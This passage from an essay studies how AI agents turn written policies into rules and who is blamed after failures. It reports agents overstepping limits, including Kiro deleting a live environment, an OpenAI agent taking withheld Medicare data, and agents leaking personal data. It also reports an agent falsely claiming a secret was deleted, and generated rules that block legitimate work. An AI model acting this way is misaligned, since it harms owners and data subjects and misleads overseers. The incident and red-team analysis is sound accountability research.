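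The language model may have interpreted all 98 correctly. The condition was lost between the rule and the enforcement point, much as in Zhou and Zhang's example, where the credential permitted sending any mail to anyone. If the clinic's manager had used such a system, and it had stored "they are looking after" as a condition, failure A would have happened despite a correct reading.

A second, strict export leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for another program to check. Until someone builds that check, this version makes the opposite error and refuses people who meet the condition. The researchers recommend the strict version for real use.

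They also sent 390 access requests to each version, and both gave the expected answer every time. Yet the second version refused 23 of the requests that the first allowed. Both could get every answer right because the expected answers came from the compiled rules, not from the original sentences. The test showed that the Policy Machine correctly applies the rules compiled for it.

### Translating the rule back into English

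NGAC-IR also checks for its own misreadings. It writes each finished rule as an English sentence, and a language model checks whether the source sentence states that rule. Five simple checks that don't use a language model cover cases where there is no rule to compare, such as a permission that the system recorded only as a fact about where data is stored. A person reviews whatever either method flags.

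This process sent 75 of the 714 sentences, about a tenth, to a reviewer. Those 75 included 26 of the 31 sentences with real errors. Another 25 were entirely correct, which added only a little unnecessary reading.

The method missed five of the 31 errors. Those five included three of the only four errors in which the rule had lost a condition, the kind that resembles failure A. Four cases are too few to give a rate, but the judge's instructions may explain the misses. The judge is told to decide whether the rule names the same resource as the sentence, or a broader, narrower or different one, but it is not told to compare conditions in this way. "Nurses can view patient records" also stays close to the wording of the manager's sentence, which may make the error harder to detect.

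The researchers also planted 650 errors in correct rules, and the judge found 94.6% of them. Each error named a broader or different resource, changed the actor or the action, swapped a permission with a prohibition, or altered an automatic response. None removed a condition, so this result doesn't show how well the judge catches failure A. The process missed seven of the 31 real errors when a judge from another model family replaced the first, and four when both judges were used.

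### Rules that stop the work

The studies above translate mostly single sentences. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from whole policy documents, written for a simulated airline and a simulated shop in τ²-bench, a public benchmark. Its system turns each document into rules that check what a customer-service agent tries to do, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund.

A language model read each document five times and proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Of these, 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules had structural faults, meaning that they referred to real operations but could not work as written. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 finished airline rules and 3 of the 5 finished shop rules could not work.

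Several of the faults would have blocked legitimate work. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every operation until authentication was complete, including the two operations that perform authentication, so no customer could be authenticated. An airline rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. The system's checks repair both faults without a language model, by comparing each rule with a list of the available operations.

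Those checks cannot detect a rule that works but means the opposite of the policy. In an earlier trial with a telecoms company, the policy required agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

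The finished rules greatly reduced violations. When the agent had the policy in its instructions but no rules, 66.3% of the changes it made for the airline broke a clause that the researchers were checking. With the rules, 2.6% did. At the shop, the figure fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 broke one of two clauses that the system had never turned into rules. One clause concerned refunds to the wrong payment method, and the other concerned exchanging an item for itself. When a clause is left out like this, a reviewer of the finished rules has no faulty rule to find.

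The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. The airline's agents must get the customer's confirmation before making changes. When a customer agrees to a list of changes, the policy can be read as letting one "yes" cover the whole list or as requiring a new confirmation for each change. The agent without rules broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each needs a new confirmation, and in 36.8% if one "yes" covers the list. With the rules, the rate is 2.6% under either reading.

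The reference rules used to check a translation can also contain the same misreading as the translation. The airline's policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, and the system turned this into a ban on the operation that edits a reservation's flights. But that operation also upgrades the cabin, which the policy allows for basic economy. The researchers made the same mistake in the reference rules they had written by hand to measure violations. When they compared the two sets on recorded conversations, the reference rules blocked all 228 of the airline operations that the generated rules blocked, including some that should have been allowed. The researchers found the mistake only after they asked a language model for a second opinion and checked each disagreement.

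### The air conditioning and the windows

A car's voice assistant offers a smaller example of a rule that depends on reading a sentence one way. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) built an assistant that compiles a car maker's written policy into checks on its own actions. Under one sentence of the policy, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must "close all windows if they are open more than 20%".

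The compiled rule runs when the assistant proposes to turn on the air conditioning. It checks the position of every window and requires the assistant to close any that are more than 20% open. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the two at the back are at 0% and 10%. The assistant must close the first two, but the rule lets the last one stay 10% open.

That reading is sensible, but the sentence could also mean that the assistant should close every window if any is open more than 20%. Under the first reading, a driver who wanted a sealed car would have to close the back window by hand. The system also checks for unnecessary actions, so it would flag the assistant for closing that window.

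In a public competition, the assistant attempted each of 30 hidden tasks three times. It succeeded on all three attempts in 53.3% of tasks, against 50.0% for the organisers' baseline, a difference of one task. It succeeded at least once in 80.0%, against 66.7%. These scores measure the whole assistant, not the accuracy of its rules alone. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency across attempts to their checks doing nothing when no compiled rule covers a task, the same gap that let through the shop's bad refunds.

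### Who notices each kind of error

Generated access rules can allow too much or block too much, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. *RAISE* (2026) separates them by testing the rules against a ceiling, the most they may allow, and a floor, the least they must allow. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two of the strongest models of 2026, had failure rates of 35.7% and 39.6% for allowing too much, and 20.3% and 12.4% for blocking too much.

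By contrast, a model that judges each request, instead of writing rules in advance, may wrongly refuse more often than it wrongly approves. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B judged 1,215 requests against existing policies. It was right on 99.1% of them, with ten wrong refusals and one wrong approval. Together, the two studies show that the balance between the two kinds of error can vary a lot. They used different tasks and policies, so they do not show that judging requests is safer than writing rules.

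The balance between blocking too much and allowing too much matters because different people notice each error. When a rule blocks too much, the person it refuses usually knows at once. The nurse on cover cannot open the record, and the telecoms agent cannot send the bill. Whether the deployer hears about it depends on whether that person realises the refusal is a mistake and has someone to tell. An airline customer told that a basic economy ticket can't be changed will probably believe it.

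When a rule allows too much, the people who use it have little reason to complain. A nurse under failure A can do her whole job and may assume the clinic meant to open the records. The patients whose records are exposed don't see the rule or the access log. The people most likely to notice are a tester who tries a request that should fail, an auditor, or an investigator after somebody has misused the access. At the shop, a customer whose refund goes to the wrong card may be happy, and the error shows up in the accounts, if it shows up at all.

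A clinic that repairs its rules only when staff complain will therefore fix those that grant too little access and leave the overly broad ones in place. Over time its rules would drift towards more access than anyone asked for, while complaints fell.

### Twenty rules at once

Organisations rarely need just one rule. If each of 20 rules has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

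0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So there is a 64% chance that at least one rule is wrong. For a 95% chance that the whole set is correct, each rule would need to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Errors are independent if an error in one rule doesn't change the chance of an error in another. That is unlikely when one model translates one document. If the model misreads "looking after", it will probably do so in every rule that uses the phrase. Some documents are also harder to translate than others. NGAC-IR made no errors in the 54 sentences about the conference system, but 23 in the 351 sentences from ACRE.

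When errors cluster like this, a set with no errors becomes more likely, although the average accuracy stays the same. Suppose half of all documents are easy, with every rule right, and half are hard, with each rule right 90% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 20 rules are right rises to about 56%. In the extreme case, where the rules in a set are either all right or all wrong, that chance is 95%. The sets that do contain errors have more of them on average.

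One wrong rule can make an access policy fail even if nineteen others are correct. A system that blocks by default allows whatever any one rule permits, so a rule that opens every record to every nurse makes a careful rule about assigned nurses irrelevant.

At NGAC-IR's overall error rate, and again assuming independence, 20 sentences would all be translated faithfully about 41% of the time. If a reviewer corrected every error that back-translation flagged, that would rise to about 87%, but most of the dropped conditions would still be missing.

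## Incident reports: how blame was assigned after real failures

Public reports of AI failures seldom trace the damage to one misread sentence like the clinic manager's. More often, an AI agent acted on someone's request, using permissions somebody had set, and broke or exposed something. Much the same people could be blamed as at the clinic, but after a real failure each has a reason to favor a particular explanation.

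### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding agent, Kiro, which can change running systems as well as write software, had caused an outage at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set-up that a service runs on), leaving a system used by customers down for 13 hours.

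The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although AWS would normally require it. A senior employee described a second outage, which other employees linked to another Amazon coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

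Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon traced the problem to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

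Both sides accept that an outage occurred in December, that engineers were using an AI tool at the time, and that the controls on a live system were too loose. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the interruption "brief" but does not say how long it lasted; the original story reported 13 hours. The technology news site GeekWire pointed out that the story had already included Amazon's explanation of user error, which the company was now repeating more forcefully.

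Amazon and the newspaper disagree about the cause. Amazon argues that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. That is probably true, but it shows only that the permissions made the deletion possible, not that an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment. By the newspaper's account, the outage required both the loose permissions and Kiro's choice. Similarly, in the clinic's failure A, a nurse can read a neighbour's file only because of the faulty rule, but nobody would call her decision to read it a coincidence. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, which would have made the point much stronger.

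Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident while saying that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing which part of the company had the problem, and it left open whether an AI tool had contributed to another disruption.

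After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. A careful company might add safeguards after any accident, so the additions alone prove little, but the choice of peer review is more informative. If one badly configured role had been the whole problem, correcting the role would have fixed it. Peer review requires a second person to check a change before it reaches a live system, and the newspaper's sources said that check was missing.

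### The engineer, the permissions and the toolmaker

The "user" in "user error" was an Amazon employee, and the permissions and the tool were also Amazon's. Attributing the failure to user error therefore kept the blame inside the company but cleared the product. Amazon had a commercial reason to want that because, as GeekWire noted, the company sells such tools to AWS customers as well as using them itself.

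The engineer contributed to the outage by letting Kiro make the changes, and anyone who changes a live system has a duty to take care. It is less clear whether the engineer could have foreseen the deletion. AWS told The Decoder that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. If the default was working, someone had either changed it or authorised the deletion. The engineer would deserve a good deal of blame for reading and approving a request to delete a live environment, but less if the team had already switched off such requests. The engineer may also not have known that their permissions were so broad, and could then reasonably have expected AWS's controls to stop anything drastic.

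Whoever configured the role also contributed to the failure and had a clear duty to get it right. Excessive permissions are a well-known fault, and AWS now sells software that looks for them in the rules governing other companies' agents. Amazon did not say who configured the role, and it may have been the same engineer. If the newspaper's sources are right, someone at AWS also let AI tools inherit all of an operator's permissions without requiring a second approval, and that decision mattered at least as much. An engineer with broad permissions may never use most of them, but an agent trying to finish a task may try any it has. Managers could have foreseen that general risk without predicting this particular deletion.

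If Kiro selected the deletion, as the sources said, its makers contributed to the failure. They evidently foresaw that it might take unwanted actions, because they built it to ask before acting. Whether that safeguard was adequate depends on what the engineer would have seen, since people are more likely to approve the deletion of a live system carelessly if the request looks like one for a routine file edit.

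On the public facts, Amazon deserves most of the blame as the deployer, for the permissions and the missing second approval. Amazon's argument does not clear it of blame as the toolmaker. The published accounts leave out the facts needed to judge how much blame the engineer deserves.

### The outdated wiki and the deleted reference

A similar argument broke out in March 2026, after Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account information and prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document for a meeting about the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

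Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Yet Amazon also said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have, and described the cause as "unrelated to AI". That description does not fit the incident well. If the engineer acted on the tool's bad advice, the tool helped cause the error, even if better systems would have contained the damage.

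Amazon's reply does not mention the deleted reference. An editor may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Either way, the first version is evidence that someone preparing the document believed AI had contributed to several incidents. The deleted phrase, "GenAI-assisted changes", could include a change that an engineer wrote after taking an AI tool's advice, so Amazon could truthfully deny that AI had written any of the code even if the phrase was accurate.

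The wiki incident is the Amazon case closest to the clinic. An AI tool read an organisation's written guidance and passed on its interpretation, and a person relied on it. Whoever maintained the wiki had left old instructions in place. The engineer might have checked the page, but had less reason to if the tool gave its advice without the source or its date. A new employee reading the same page could have made the same mistake, though an experienced colleague might have known it was out of date.

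The two sides also disagree about what Amazon changed afterwards. Roytburg, citing CNBC, describes a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* reports that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. *Developments in Accountable AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, nonetheless presents the extra reviews as fact and draws a lesson from them about human oversight.

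### A user who blamed himself

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a live system in much the same way and took the blame himself. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to update a website. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real and which were safe to delete. The automation erased the site's network, its services and a database holding years of course data. AWS support helped him recover the data. In his own account, Grigorev admitted that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish.

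His self-criticism is justified on all three questions. He made the set-up mistake, the system was his to protect, and he could have insisted on approving each deletion. He was also the principal, the approver and the deployer, so nobody else on his side could share the blame. But his account does not show what Anthropic could have done differently. A tool might have checked whether the database was live, or refused to delete it without a separate confirmation. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when the article appeared.

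Claude Code and Kiro both let users decide how often the tool must ask permission. This gives users real control, but it also lets a company respond to almost any failure by pointing to a stricter setting the user could have chosen. That criticism is fair if the user understood the risk and turned off the requests to save time. It is much weaker if the tool asks about harmless steps so often that people stop reading the requests.

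### An approval from the wrong person

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The team published the agents' chat logs. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent ran on an isolated machine and had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions. The team put no restrictions on which tools the agents could use.

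In one case, a researcher named Natalie gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by Chris, and asked it to keep the secret. When she later asked Ash to delete the email about the password, it had no tool for deleting individual messages. It offered to reset the entire email account instead, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its local email set-up and claimed that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message on the email provider's website. He wrote, "You broke my toy", and had to reinstall the software.

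A log of this exchange would correctly record that a human approved the reset twice. An investigator who stopped there might blame human error, but Natalie, who gave the approval, had no authority over the account. She did contribute to the failure, and the word "nuclear" gave her fair warning. Chris and his colleagues had given the agent the ability to wipe the account but not to delete a single email, and nothing in the set-up reserved such a decision for the owner. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible when an agent faces conflicting demands like these, and say they have no answer. They use "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

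Another AI agent was less hesitant and blamed Ash alone. Ash had posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and people outside the laboratory then told the researchers that this agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information without authorisation. The charge was factually wrong, because Natalie had given Ash the password herself and the email still existed.

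In a different case, an agent disclosed an invented owner's Social Security number, bank details and medical information to someone who was not the owner. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the person who requested the emails is responsible, or whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards, and they leave that question open too. Both can deserve blame, because the requester wanted information they had no right to and the creator could have prevented the disclosure.

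These cases prove that such failures can happen, which was the purpose of the study. They can't show how often failures happen, because the participants were trying to cause them in an early version of the system. But outsiders can check the researchers' account of what the agents wrote in chat, which they cannot do in the Kiro case.

### Three months to tell a government

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system while the company was training and evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI had both made and deployed the agent, so it had no customer to blame. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, an article in the Portuguese business newspaper Dinheiro Vivo. After failing to get some of the data from one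 agency, the agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files.

Nobody could fairly read a request to research public spending as permission to take data that an agency has withheld. OpenAI has not argued otherwise, and most of the criticism has been about how long it took to find and disclose what had happened. The chronology comes mainly from the Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released to parliament.

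| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
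| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions in parliament | 109 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office knew. For the first 54 days, the company apparently had not noticed what its agent had done. It found out when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because the company then knew enough to warn the agency.

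The Australian government was responsible for the remaining nine days of delay. OpenAI sent its warning to a government agency's address for security tips from the public, an inbox that staff checked once a day. They then spent several days confirming the problem before alerting other parts of government. A more prominent warning would probably have shortened the delay, but the agency also chose whom to tell and when.

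Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the company at the parliamentary hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, quotes him as saying that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough.

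The explanations are compatible, and both describe choices by people at OpenAI, so nobody at the hearing could plausibly have blamed the 29 days on the AI. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The agency had a duty to secure its vulnerable portal, so it bears some blame for the access. That does not reduce OpenAI's blame for failing to contain its agent, and it is irrelevant to the month of silence.

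The hearing provided a forum, an explanation and the chance to ask questions, which are much of what Bovens means by accountability. The consequences are less clear. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any for this incident. But the government called the company's disclosure inadequate and accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting compulsory, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). KBC reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

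Accounts of the incident still conflict. In its first email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Dinheiro Vivo later listed credentials among what the model had viewed. OpenAI may have learned more by then, or the newspaper may have made a mistake. Finding out what agents did is also expensive. ACS reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, with help from AI models.

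### Colorado's benefits system

Human programmers have also turned guidance into the wrong rules, and one well-known case did more lasting harm than the Kiro outage. Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, describes it in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In 2004, Colorado introduced a computer system that decided who could receive public benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Programmers translating federal and state rules into code built more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

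These limits were mistranslations, in the sense used for the clinic. Because they were too strict, they harmed applicants who needed help and had little chance of knowing that the computer was wrong. A caseworker who delivered the refusal would have been the easiest person to blame, and might have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The programmers introduced the errors, but the state chose to rely on the code for decisions and had a duty to check it against the law. Citron objects more broadly that programmers who change a rule while encoding it make policy without the authority or public scrutiny that rule-making requires.

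Colorado's errors were easier to investigate because the guidance was law. Anyone with access to the code could compare it with the law and identify the misreading. In the Amazon cases, the public has neither the engineers' instructions nor the records of what the tools did with them.

### Which failures become public

Colorado is also the only case here in which a system mainly refused people something they should have had. The others involve deletion, disclosure or unauthorised access, which journalists are more likely to report than a nurse being unable to open a record. A collection of press reports will therefore underrepresent failures like the clinic's failure B.

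Which incidents become public also depends on chance and on people's choices. The Kiro story depended on people inside Amazon talking to a newspaper. ACS reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare incident "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. An organisation that found a similar failure and kept quiet would look safer than one that reported it, so the number of public incidents is a poor way to compare companies.

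The organisations that know most about an incident often have the strongest interest in how others describe it. Amazon had such an interest because it sells the tool involved, and the Australian government had its own concerns. Documents in ACS show that the agency's head of security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare incident without mutual agreement. Leaks can also be biased, because employees who speak anonymously may be unhappy with the tools their managers want them to use.

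Kiro's log of that December session could settle much of the argument. It should show whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment, what information the request gave the engineer, and who, if anyone, approved the deletion.

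## Experiments: whom people blame when an AI acts for someone

After the Kiro outage, Amazon and its critics disagreed about what had happened, and many of the people assigning blame had something to gain. Experiments avoid both problems because researchers invent a failure, state the facts, and ask people with no stake whom they blame. The results show whom people tend to blame, but not whether the blame is deserved.

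### Jurors and a deleted database

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in invented lawsuits. Each person judged two of four cases, and in every case the victim had lost $100,000.

- Data loss: an AI system deletes a shop's records while trying to speed up someone else's website.
- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback on it. The system trains on the upload, strangers extract long passages from it, and the publisher cancels the author's contract.
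- Fake kidnapping: a fan makes recordings in which an influencer seems to beg for her life, one with an AI system and the rest with older software. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays. Nobody can tell which tool made it.
- Weight-loss plan: a man passes on a diet from an AI system and adds his own advice to fast. His friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the system's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting puts him in hospital.

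The data-loss case most resembles the clinic. Mr U owns a restaurant and shares a web server with Mr V, who runs an electronics shop and manages the server for both. Mr U gives an AI system the password and tells it, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" The system finds that the server is full. It assumes that ordering and delivery data more than a week old is irrelevant, because customers' complaints about food deliveries have to be settled within two days. It deletes this data without asking, and most of it belongs to Mr V.

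The system turned a complaint about speed into a rule about which records to delete. Making room on a full server is a reasonable response to the complaint, but deleting a business's orders without asking is hard to defend. The other two men also made mistakes. Mr U never mentioned that the server held someone else's data, and Mr V ignored two emails from the server company recommending backups and clear labels.

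Participants first learned that "legally relevant fault" means a careless act without which the harm would probably not have happened, and which could foreseeably lead to that kind of harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. The study calls this company the deployer, but the company also made the system, so it resembles the clinic's software provider more than the clinic. In a second round, the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.

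In the first round, 69 of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both cases gave the AI some of the fault at least once (36%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 43%). Of 389 individual judgements, 97 (25%) gave the AI some fault. The rate was 40% for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet, where the researchers had written the facts so that the company had not clearly contributed to the harm.

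Participants had different ideas of what they were blaming. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no blame on the company, which had not been directly involved. Another gave the AI 35% but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Once the AI is removed from the list of parties to blame, the second participant could easily shift its share to the company, but the first has already decided that the company did nothing wrong.

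How far participants saw AI as having a mind was at most weakly related to the fault they assigned. The researchers asked them how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure. The correlations between these answers and the fault assigned were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither differed reliably from zero.

### Where the AI's share of the blame went

When the AI is no longer on the list of parties to blame, its share of the blame has to go to the others. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when that share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. They use two benchmarks for how a consistent juror would reassign the blame, and the amount of leakage they find depends on the benchmark.

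Under the absolute benchmark, the company takes over the AI's whole share and nobody else's share changes. Under the proportional benchmark, the three remaining parties keep the same shares relative to one another, and the numbers rise until they add up to 100 again. If the AI's share was a, each remaining share s becomes

100s / (100 − a).

Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way in the first round, but each gave a different answer in the second.

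| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Company ("deployer") | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute benchmark | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second round, participant P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second round, participant P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second round, participant P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

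P167 moved the AI's entire share to the company, so no blame leaked. P099 kept the proportions, which counts as leakage under the absolute benchmark but not the proportional one. P033's answers count as leakage under both. This participant more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, even though the company now had to answer for its own system.

By the absolute benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional benchmark, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). That count excludes two judgements that had given the AI all the fault, which left no proportions to preserve. Both counts ignore very small changes.

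The 73% figure supports the claim that when jurors cannot blame the AI, victims and users usually end up with a larger share of the blame. That matters to anyone who thinks the company should answer for everything its system does. The figure does not show that jurors turned against the victim or the user, because it includes jurors like P099, whose view of the three parties has not changed. The 27% figure is better evidence of a change of view, since it counts only people who raised the victim's or the user's share by more than the arithmetic required. Those 26 judgements are about 7% of all those in the study.

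Even the 27% may overstate the effect of removing the AI. No group answered a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the change could come from participants reconsidering their answers. Forgetting probably doesn't explain it, because the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers. The counts can also include a juror who moved blame from the user to the victim without reducing the company's share.

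### The path model of blame

Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions based on Malle and colleagues' path model of blame. In this model, people assign blame for an unintentional harm by asking the questions about duty and prevention already applied to the clinic. If someone caused the harm on purpose, blame depends on that person's reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote the data-loss case to give definite answers. Mr V should have protected the data, because he had promised to manage the server properly, and he could have done so by making backups. Mr U and the company could each have prevented the loss, but the researchers stipulated that neither had a duty to. The model therefore predicts that Mr V will get the most fault and the other two roughly equal amounts. In the second round, participants gave Mr V 41% of the fault on average, whereas the researchers had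 designed the case with 50% in mind.

Participants were told that the company was not required to check who owned the data on the server. That stipulation is easy to dispute, because they were also told that the company could easily have built the system to ask before deleting files, and many people would say it should have. A juror who accepted the study's account of everyone's duties had less reason to blame the company than one who decided independently what the company should have done.

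The model was good at predicting which party would get more fault. The researchers compared pairs of parties who, in a participant's view, had both caused the harm unintentionally. The party with more of the two remaining factors, duty and ability, received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting equal shares. When a participant gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% after shuffling.

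Duty and ability mattered more in these results than in Mandel's experiment, where only causal impact predicted blame. But Nguyen and colleagues had just trained their participants to think about care and foreseeability, and had asked them about duty and ability minutes before they assigned fault. This preparation is reasonable in a study of trials, since jurors also receive instructions, but people reading about a failure in the news have not had it.

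A third round tested whether jurors would change their findings once they saw the dollar amounts that resulted. Participants used a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars, and about two-thirds of them worked under a legal rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies a victim any money if he is even slightly at fault. Few people moved across a threshold. It happened in 10 of 258 judgements under those rules, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without one. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they raised the share of findings that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

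The people who crossed a threshold and gave a reason cited facts, and none mentioned money. One had blamed Mr V for 50% of the data loss, which under the rule would have left him with nothing, then lowered the figure to 49% as "a small adjustment". Jurors' written explanations are therefore a poor guide to why they changed their numbers, although so few did so that the changes made little difference to the overall results.

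### When the AI chooses the method

Mr U's request was careless at worst. People judge a user very differently when the instruction asks for the harm directly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied whether the instruction did so in a story about a bank robbery. Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers its options, decides that hacking bank accounts is best, and steals millions of dollars.

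Participants from the UK and the US rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without it. About 50 to 85 participants read each version of the story. The table gives the average blame ratings.

| What happens in the story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
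|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Brown tells the AI to generate money, and it decides to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets its own goal and decides to hack the bank | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells Brown to generate money, and he decides to hack the bank | 94 | 26 |

Ratings for causing the losses followed the same pattern. When Brown named only the goal, the AI scored 80 and he scored 51. When he also named the method, he scored 82 and the AI scored 62, although the AI still carried out the theft. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the ratings were close to those when Brown named only the goal.

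Carro and Lagnado attribute this to the AI's autonomy. In their view, people hold the AI responsible for a choice it made and treat it more like a tool when it follows orders. That is plausible, but in the first two stories, only the man who names the method asks for a crime, and he is described as "a malicious user". Readers may blame him for wanting to rob a bank, however autonomous they think the AI is. A story in which the user specified a harmless method and the AI carried it out badly would separate the two explanations.

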